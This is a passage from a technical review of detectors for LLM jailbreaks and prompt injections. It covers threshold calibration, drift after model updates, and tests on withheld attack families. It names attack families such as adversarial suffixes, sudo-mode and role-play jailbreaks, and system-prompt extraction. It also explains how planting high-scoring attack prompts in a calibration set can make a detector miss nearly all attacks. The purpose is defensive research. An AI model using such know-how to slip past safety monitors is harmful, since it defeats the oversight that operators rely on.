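If prompts in the same row count as ties worth half a win, both attacks have an AUROC of about 0.94. A 5% limit on false positives puts the threshold at 8, where the detector catches 75% of the spread-out attack and none of the clustered one. Lowering the threshold to 6 raises the false-positive rate to 8% and catches all of the clustered attack. The jump in SAA detection on Llama-2, described earlier, fits this pattern.

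The published SAA prompts all contain the same request with different suffixes, which alone could explain why their scores cluster. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore put 850 different harmful requests into SAA's prompt template. MTK still caught only 11% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffixes, it caught 94% and 97%, so on these two models the suffix hides the attack.

Other detectors have similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. At a 1% limit, no internal detector caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average. Perplexity was close to chance over the twelve families together, with an average AUROC between 0.52 and 0.60. A designer looking only at that average would see no reason to keep it, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models.

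### Adding examples of the missed attack

When a detector misses a family of attacks, the obvious response is to give the detector some examples of it. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK, which has 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the model, MTK sorts the references by how close they are to the new prompt and averages the positions of the nearest harmless ones. For example, if the order is harmless, malicious, harmless, harmless, the harmless references are in positions 1, 3 and 4, which average 2.67. MTK then flags prompts whose averages across the layers are unusual for harmless text.

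The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts resembling SAA, none of which appeared in the test, and recalibrated the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each cell below gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families.

| Model | Original references | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
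|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% / 61% | 0% / 56% | 71% / 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 79% | 0.2% / 79% | 100% / 73% |
| Mistral | 44% / 47% | 36% / 42% | 32% / 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% / 56% | 1% / 56% | 100% / 49% |

On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell by about six percentage points. The average over all twelve still rose from 72% to 75%, so it doesn't show the loss. On Mistral, the new references worsened detection of both SAA and the other families. The control had little effect on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the SAA-like prompts caused the changes there. On Llama-2, the other families lost as much under the control, so that loss can't be attributed to the SAA-like prompts.

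This is the same trade-off that image detectors showed when designers fitted them to FGSM. It also makes a single test result hard to trust. On Mistral, SAA detection on the same test prompts ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which references were randomly drawn. On every model, the random draw in MTK's published configuration ranked first or second among about 50 by average AUROC, so a designer who draws new references should expect somewhat worse results.

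### When the protected model changes

A detector that reads a model's internal values can lose its calibration even if the users stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of a language model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with a later version. They examined 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for 18 cases in total.

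In ten cases the false-positive rate at least doubled. The largest rise, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came when a chat version of Mistral replaced the base model. When one Mistral chat model was updated to the next, the false-positive rate fell by about 95% and detection dropped from 74% to 37%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every case, so a designer who checked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

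Eight of the ten rises were in the first half of the study. Most of those updates turned a base model into a chat model, and the researchers gave the chat models prompts without their usual formatting. Several later updates from one chat model to another barely changed the rate. Big changes to a model are therefore riskier than small ones, although the study can't separate the effect of the update from that of the missing formatting.

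*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that probes mostly survive quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, but often fail after fine-tuning. Duan advises rechecking probes after fine-tuning by default. That is sensible, but the recheck has to include the threshold, because none of Shire and Kim's 18 cases counts as a failure under Duan's criteria, which use AUROC.

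Resetting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set a new threshold from their scores. This brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in each of the nine cases they repaired. But resetting the threshold doesn't always restore detection. In the case where the false-positive rate had risen most, the detector caught 79% of harmful prompts with the old threshold, but only by flagging 15% of harmless ones. With the new threshold it caught 35%, slightly less than the 40% it caught before the update.

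### Collecting a new calibration set

These results suggest the following routine:

1. Take a random sample of recent inputs as they arrive, before the detector has removed any, and limit how many can come from one user.
2. Score them and have people label the highest-scoring ones. Remove only confirmed attacks.
3. Store the inputs themselves, not just their scores, where no outsider can change them.
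4. Set the threshold by rank. Then measure the false-positive rate on a separate sample of normal inputs and the detection rate for each known attack family.
5. Repeat this after any change to the protected model, its prompt format or the detector's references, and whenever a labelled sample shows that the false-positive rate has moved.

The first step matters because a sample of inputs that passed the detector leaves out the normal inputs with the highest scores. If the false-positive limit is 5%, recalibrating on such a sample raises the actual rate to 9.75%, and doing so twice more raises it to 18.5%.

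Deleting every high-scoring input in the second step causes the same problem. Suppose all 1,000 calibration inputs are normal and the false-positive limit is 1%. If the designer deletes the ten highest scores as suspicious, the rank rule chooses the 982nd lowest of the remaining 990 as the threshold, and the true false-positive rate averages 1.9%. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proposes labelling the highest-scoring inputs by hand for this reason. Around 50 labels can be enough, because only the inputs near the top have much influence on the threshold.

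### Attackers in the calibration data

A few attacks overlooked in the calibration set usually make the detector too lenient. Bashari and colleagues show that if attacks tend to score higher than normal inputs, the overlooked ones raise the threshold, which reduces detection but doesn't add false alarms. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for physics data, but warns that the false-alarm limit can fail if an adversary chooses the stray inputs, if they have low scores, or if they are used to train the score.

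An attacker can exploit this loss of detection by getting attack prompts into the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 1% limit, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, so ten attack prompts that score above every normal prompt would push the threshold above all normal scores. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of their 1,000 stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones, the recalibrated detector caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

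An attacker must control far more of the calibration set to cause false alarms than to raise the threshold. If a share e of the set is filled with prompts that score very low, a false-positive limit of α becomes an actual rate of about α/(1 − e), so doubling the rate would require filling half the set. The main danger is therefore a small number of high-scoring attacks, which hand-labelling is also most likely to find.

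Some designers might avoid labelling by adjusting the threshold so that the detector always flags the same share of traffic. Shire and Kim tested a method of this kind, which keeps the threshold at the same rank in unlabelled traffic when the model is updated. This method raises the threshold when attacks become more common. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, it detected only 21% to 32% of them, compared with 35% to 72% after recalibration on stored harmless prompts.

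Detectors that update their own reference examples can fail without any attacker. Balachandran studied a type that adds the most suspicious recent inputs to a bank of outliers and scores new inputs by comparing them with that bank. If a batch contains no outliers, the detector adds normal inputs instead, which makes similar normal inputs look more suspicious, so they get added too. When outliers were rare and came in bursts, normal inputs ended up making up over 90% of the bank. When the detector instead chose what to add by comparing inputs with a fixed set of normal ones, that share stayed at about 11% or less, but detection didn't improve.

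### Telling a shift from an attack

Unlabelled scores can't always show whether normal inputs have changed. Suppose a threshold that used to flag 5% of inputs now flags 975 out of 10,000. Normal inputs may score higher than before, or the same scores may come from 500 attacks that score like the top 5% of normal inputs and 9,500 unchanged normal inputs, 475 of which are flagged.

If normal inputs have shifted, the designer must raise the threshold until the detector flags only 500 of the 975 inputs. If the extra inputs are attacks, the same change cuts detection from 100% to about 51%. Balachandran proves that every method that doesn't use labels faces this trade-off. A method that stays within the false-positive limit α under a shift can't be guaranteed to catch more than α/(π + α(1 − π)) of attacks like these, where π is the share of inputs that are attacks.

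Labeling a random sample of 100 flagged inputs is enough to distinguish the two cases in this example. Nearly all would be harmless after a shift, while about half would be attacks in the other case. *ASAT* (2025) uses human labels to update both the detector's score and its threshold while controlling false positives. Its guarantee assumes that the outliers keep coming from the same distribution, and the paper suggests restarting the method when a change is detected. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tracks a threshold's total error rate, including both false alarms and missed outliers, and signals when the model needs updating. Measuring that rate also requires knowing which inputs were outliers.

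An automatic monitor can help decide when to label. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tests a monitor that compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when their distributions differ too much. It detected 87% of the shifts in the experiment. But most of the shifted inputs were harmful prompts and the reference prompts were harmless, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a change in normal inputs alone. Without recalibration on representative traffic, its false alarms also became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed production traffic. An alarm is therefore a good reason to label a sample, but not to change the threshold automatically.

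If a detector reads a model's internal values, the designer can check the threshold more directly after each update by running the stored normal inputs through the new model and counting how many exceed the old threshold. Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It caught 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised an alarm in 11% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 2%. The count can't reveal a change in users, because the stored inputs stay the same, so the designer still needs fresh labelled samples between updates.

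## Testing the detector on withheld attacks

A designer can estimate how a detector will handle future attacks by treating a known attack as if it were new. The designer withholds every example of that attack until the detector's design is final, then measures how many the detector flags. How well the result predicts performance on new attacks depends on what else was in the training data.

### How to withhold an attack

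The test has six steps:

1. Sort the known attacks into groups by mechanism, so that attacks that work in similar ways are in the same group.
2. Set one group aside. Use only the other groups to train the detector, tune its settings and choose between versions of it.
3. Set the threshold by rank on normal inputs, and don't change it afterwards.
4. Run the withheld group and a fresh sample of normal inputs through the detector.
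5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other groups, starting with an untrained detector each time.
6. Report the false-positive rate, each attack's detection rate, the lowest of these rates and their average.

Grouping attacks by mechanism keeps attacks similar to the withheld one out of the training data. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), a detector trained on a version of FGSM recognised two multi-step variants of it but failed on the other attacks. A designer who tested the detector only on those variants would have thought it generalised.

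Step 2 prevents leaks, which can greatly inflate scores. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained jailbreak detectors on four public collections of prompts and tested them on five others. Gemma-2B, a small language model fine-tuned as a detector, caught 67% of the attacks and had an F1 score of 0.80. After training on a random mixture of all nine collections, it had an F1 score of 0.997 on the same test. But the mixture came from the same pool of prompts as the test set, so it probably contained many of the test prompts. Attacks also made up 97% of the test set, so even a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.985. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a detection rate of 99.9% on a set of Russian prompt injections but warns that its model had seen part of the set, so the figure is not an independent estimate of generalisation.

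Setting the threshold using only normal inputs stops the designer from choosing a value because it catches the withheld attack. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) instead tunes the threshold on both normal prompts and the remaining attacks. This keeps the withheld attack out of tuning, but the threshold still depends on which attacks remain, as the halfway threshold did.

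The choice of normal inputs can also make the detector look better than it is. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a test that withholds both the attacks and the normal sessions recorded on the same computers. Otherwise the detector would be trained on those computers' normal behavior, which might not be available to it before a real attack.

Withholding only one group of attacks can make the wrong detector look better. In the experiment by Osakabe and colleagues, their detector would have looked better than the Mahalanobis detector in a test on JSMA alone and worse in a test on FGSM alone.

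### What an average can hide

Here are invented results for a detector tested on four withheld attacks:

| Withheld attack | Examples | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Changes to a few pixels | 300 | 297 | 99% |
| Random search | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Boundary-seeking | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| All examples | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The detector catches 90% of the examples overall, but an attacker who uses the boundary-seeking method gets past it 89% of the time. The overall rate also depends on how many examples of each attack the tester happened to collect, and it falls to 77% if each attack counts equally.

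*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a detector that caught 22 of 30 prompt injections hidden in business documents, or 73%. It caught all 18 attacks from three families, three of six from a fourth, and only one of six that tried to extract the model's hidden instructions. Six examples are too few for a precise rate, since one in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. Still, a designer can use the family figures to decide where to look next, which the average alone wouldn't show.

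Even the lowest detection rate for any single attack can be too optimistic if the attacker can try several methods on the same input. If a detector catches 90% of the images altered by each of five attacks but misses different images each time, half of the images have a version that gets through. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts an image as detected only if the detector flags every altered version that fools the classifier.

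They applied this rule to feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, using attacks that limit the sum of the pixel changes. The AUROC was 0.93 for attacks that raise the usual training loss and 0.75 under the stricter rule. Most of the drop comes from attacks that push the image to where the classifier is least certain, since the AUROC on those alone was 0.74. The stricter rule is appropriate when an attacker can make many attempts, but its results are hard to compare between papers because each attack added to the test can only make an image harder to count as detected.

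### Four tests that sound alike

Researchers use "unseen" and "new" for tests of very different difficulty:

| Test | Example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| New strength | Train on FGSM with ε = 0.25, test with ε = 0.1 | The detector copes with a weaker version of the attack |
| Near variant | Train on some wordings of an attack, test on others | The detector doesn't need the exact wording |
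| Different mechanism | Train on FGSM and PGD, test on JSMA | The detector can catch an attack that works differently |
| All attacks in training, separate results | Train on FGSM, PGD and JSMA, test on new examples of each | One detector can handle several known attacks |

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests a detector on near variants of known attacks. The attacks are prompt injections built from interchangeable parts, such as a condition, a trigger and the instruction to carry out. The detector was trained on attacks built from 70% of the parts and tested on attacks built from the other 30%. It caught 88% of the test attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.7%. Every part of the test attacks was new to the detector, but they worked in the same way as the training attacks.

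Good results on near variants of known attacks are weak evidence that a detector will catch attacks that work differently. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) found this with network intrusion detectors. Zaro had planned to use slightly altered records of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and added withheld attack families only to check whether the stand-ins were realistic. The stand-ins proved unrealistic, and the paper became about that mismatch.

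The experiment used four detectors and six families of attack, including password guessing and port scanning. Zaro set each threshold to flag 1% of normal traffic and repeated everything with five random splits. The detectors caught at least 99.9% of known attacks. When Zaro altered the features that an attacker controls, such as packet sizes and timing, they still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% under the most effective alteration tested. With a whole family withheld, the average detection rates were much lower:

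| Detector | Average detection rate on withheld families |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 22.8% |

Detectors that learned only from normal traffic did not close the gap, and all four detectors also showed a gap on a second dataset. The results on withheld attacks may overstate how well the detectors handle new ones, because Zaro counts denial-of-service attacks from one machine and from many machines as separate families, so each stayed in the training data while the other was withheld.

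In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) are unusually careful about training on every attack and reporting the results separately. Their detector records which parts of an image classifier are active and how they connect, and a second network classifies the resulting graph. After training on six attacks together, the detector was at least 99.75% accurate on new examples of each. They call this result multi-attack robustness rather than "attack-agnostic", because the detector had been trained on all six attacks.

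They also ran a harder test, training the detector on three white-box attacks and testing it on three black-box ones, then the reverse. Accuracy was between 96.7% and 100%. This is evidence of transfer, but it is weaker than it looks. The figures are consistent with a test of only 30 altered and 30 normal images per attack, and a detector that misses 9% of an attack's images would still catch all 30 in about one test out of 17. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, roughly ten times the 8/255 limit common in CIFAR-10 experiments, so they may have left unusually strong traces. White-box and black-box attacks also differ in the attacker's access to the model, but they can work in similar ways. SPSA, one of the black-box attacks, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs and then takes steps much as PGD does.

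### Withholding a whole dataset

Collections of malicious prompts differ in source, format and writing style as well as in the attacks they contain. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how much detectors depend on these differences. The study combined 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract passwords, and ordinary text such as Enron emails.

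The detector was a linear probe on a language model's internal values at the end of the user's message. Fomin compared two tests. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all but one dataset and tests on the one left out. Fomin merged two very similar datasets, leaving 17 rounds. The table gives the AUROC over all test prompts together.

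| Language model | Cross-validation | Whole dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four detectors scored almost equally well in cross-validation, but their results on withheld datasets differed by up to nine points. Results also varied widely between datasets. On Llama, the probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. It caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

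### How a detector learns the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only normal ones. A detector can therefore get many labels right by recognising the dataset. For example, it can label any prompt that looks like an Enron email as normal. This shortcut works in cross-validation but not on a dataset the detector has never seen.

Fomin showed that a simple classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal values as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

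To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin retrained the detector without each dataset in turn and compared the weights:

retention of feature j = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector and 0.4 after one dataset is removed, its retention is at most 0.2. Fomin called features with a retention below 0.5 shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the Llama share from 14% to 56%.

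Removing the 14 features from the Llama detector lowered its AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, have more direct evidence that probes rely on superficial patterns. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets but caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two withheld datasets. They then made malicious prompts harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. Probes trained on the original datasets flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly passed between 83% and 100%. The phrasing must have caused many of the false alarms, because the requests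 were harmless both times.

### Fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways to make the detector less dependent on individual datasets. The table shows how each changed overall accuracy on withheld datasets, in percentage points. Fomin tested the last one on Gemma and the others on Llama.

| Fix | Change |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
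| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and normal prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Remove the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry some information about attacks too, which would explain why removing them doesn't help overall.

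David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later achieved a modest improvement. After the user's message, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify it, then read the model's internal values at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC on withheld datasets by up to about 0.04. On two of the three models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin present the method as a better way to rank prompts, not as a way to close the gap.

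### What the dataset test leaves uncertain

Withholding a dataset may not withhold its attack mechanism, because another dataset may contain the same kind of attack. This overlap makes the test easier, while a change of format can make it harder. Fomin notes that the result can overstate or understate how well the detector would work in real use, depending on which datasets a designer includes.

Some of the drop in AUROC may also come from how the test combines results. It withholds normal datasets as well as malicious ones, so it also measures changes in normal text. It then pools scores from 17 separately trained detectors, which may use slightly different scales. David and Fomin avoided part of this problem by comparing every malicious dataset with the same set of normal prompts. But datasets with only one kind of prompt don't explain the whole gap, because accuracy still fell by an average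 of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix normal and malicious prompts.

For Gemma and the two Qwen models, Fomin picked the layer with the best overall accuracy on withheld datasets, which made the reported gap smaller. A designer can't do this for a future attack. The accuracy figures also use a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of one set on normal prompts. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, so the fixed threshold caused part of the poor accuracy on some of them.

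Majhi and colleagues found a similar drop with a different kind of detector. A classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.5% of attacks from familiar collections but only 27% from withheld ones. In their combined system, a fast classifier passes prompts to a stronger one when its confidence is low. The fast classifier labelled 72% of the withheld attacks harmless with high confidence, so the stronger classifier never received them. Low confidence is therefore not a reliable way to spot new attacks.

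### Withholding a type of jailbreak

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts by the trick each one uses. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to detect jailbreaks, and withheld five types from training, one at a time. When the training data included all types, BERT caught 98.3% of jailbreaks.

| Withheld type | What the prompt does | Detection rate |
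|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to switch on an administrator mode | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to act as if it were jailbroken | 96% |
| Character role play | Gives the model a character to play | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Offers moral reasons to break the rules | 92% |

The first three types all claim some special privilege, so when one of them was withheld, the detector still trained on two similar types. Ethical appeal had no similar type in training, and the detector did worst on it. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more a jailbreak differs from those in training, the less likely a detector is to catch it.

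That explanation is plausible, but these results support it only weakly. The training data included two attack types related to simulated jailbreaking, yet the detector did no better on it than on role play. People had labelled only ten prompts as ethical appeals. A classifier with an accuracy of just over 80% assigned many of the other labels, so some prompts of the withheld type probably stayed in training under another label. Withholding all three privilege types at once would have tested the explanation better.

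Fomin tested this by withholding whole categories of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plain harmful requests. The Llama probe labelled 71.1% of their prompts correctly when one dataset was withheld at a time, but only 44.6% when both were. Withholding all the jailbreak datasets together, rather than one at a time, lowered accuracy on them by just one point, and doing the same with the hidden instructions lowered it by less than one. A shared category name therefore doesn't guarantee that training on one dataset helps with another, and designers should try more than one way of grouping the attacks.

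### What a pass says about the next attack

Some detectors score almost perfectly on withheld attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested four families of attack that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. It withheld each family in turn and caught at least 99.9% of every family with no false positives. *BASIS* (2026) trained a detector on each of six types of prompt injection, and each detector separated the other five types from normal prompts with a perfect AUROC. These results are good evidence that the detectors would catch another attack of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that they would catch one with a different aim or form. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* also warns that a near-perfect AUROC doesn't rule out that a detector relies on a shortcut.

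Even under generous assumptions, testing on a few withheld groups of attacks shows little about the worst case. Suppose a designer tests a finished detector on k groups that had no part in its design, and the next attack comes from the same source as those groups. By the argument behind the rank rule, the chance that the detection rate for the next attack is lower than for all k groups is up to 1/(k + 1). That is 14% with six groups, and lowering it to 5% takes 19. The calculation also gives no limit on how much lower the rate could be. Adding examples to a group doesn't help, so the 850 published SAA prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues examined count as only one group, because they all came from one attack.

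The next attack is also unlikely to come from the same source as the withheld ones. Attackers drop methods that detectors block and look for ones that work, so new attacks may be harder to detect than old ones even if their inventors never saw this detector. An attacker who does know the detector can search directly for its weaknesses, and no set of withheld attacks can represent that search.

The designer can also weaken the evidence. If they change the detector after seeing a poor result on a withheld group, that group becomes a known attack, and they need another group for the final test. Most designers will also train the final version on every group, so the detector they deploy differs somewhat from every version they tested. The extra examples usually improve detection of the attacks they come from but can reduce detection of others, as the SAA-like references did on Llama-3.

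The closest substitute for a future attack is one that appeared after the designer froze the detector and its threshold, because it can't have influenced either. Each new attack is a fair test only until the designer uses it to improve the detector.
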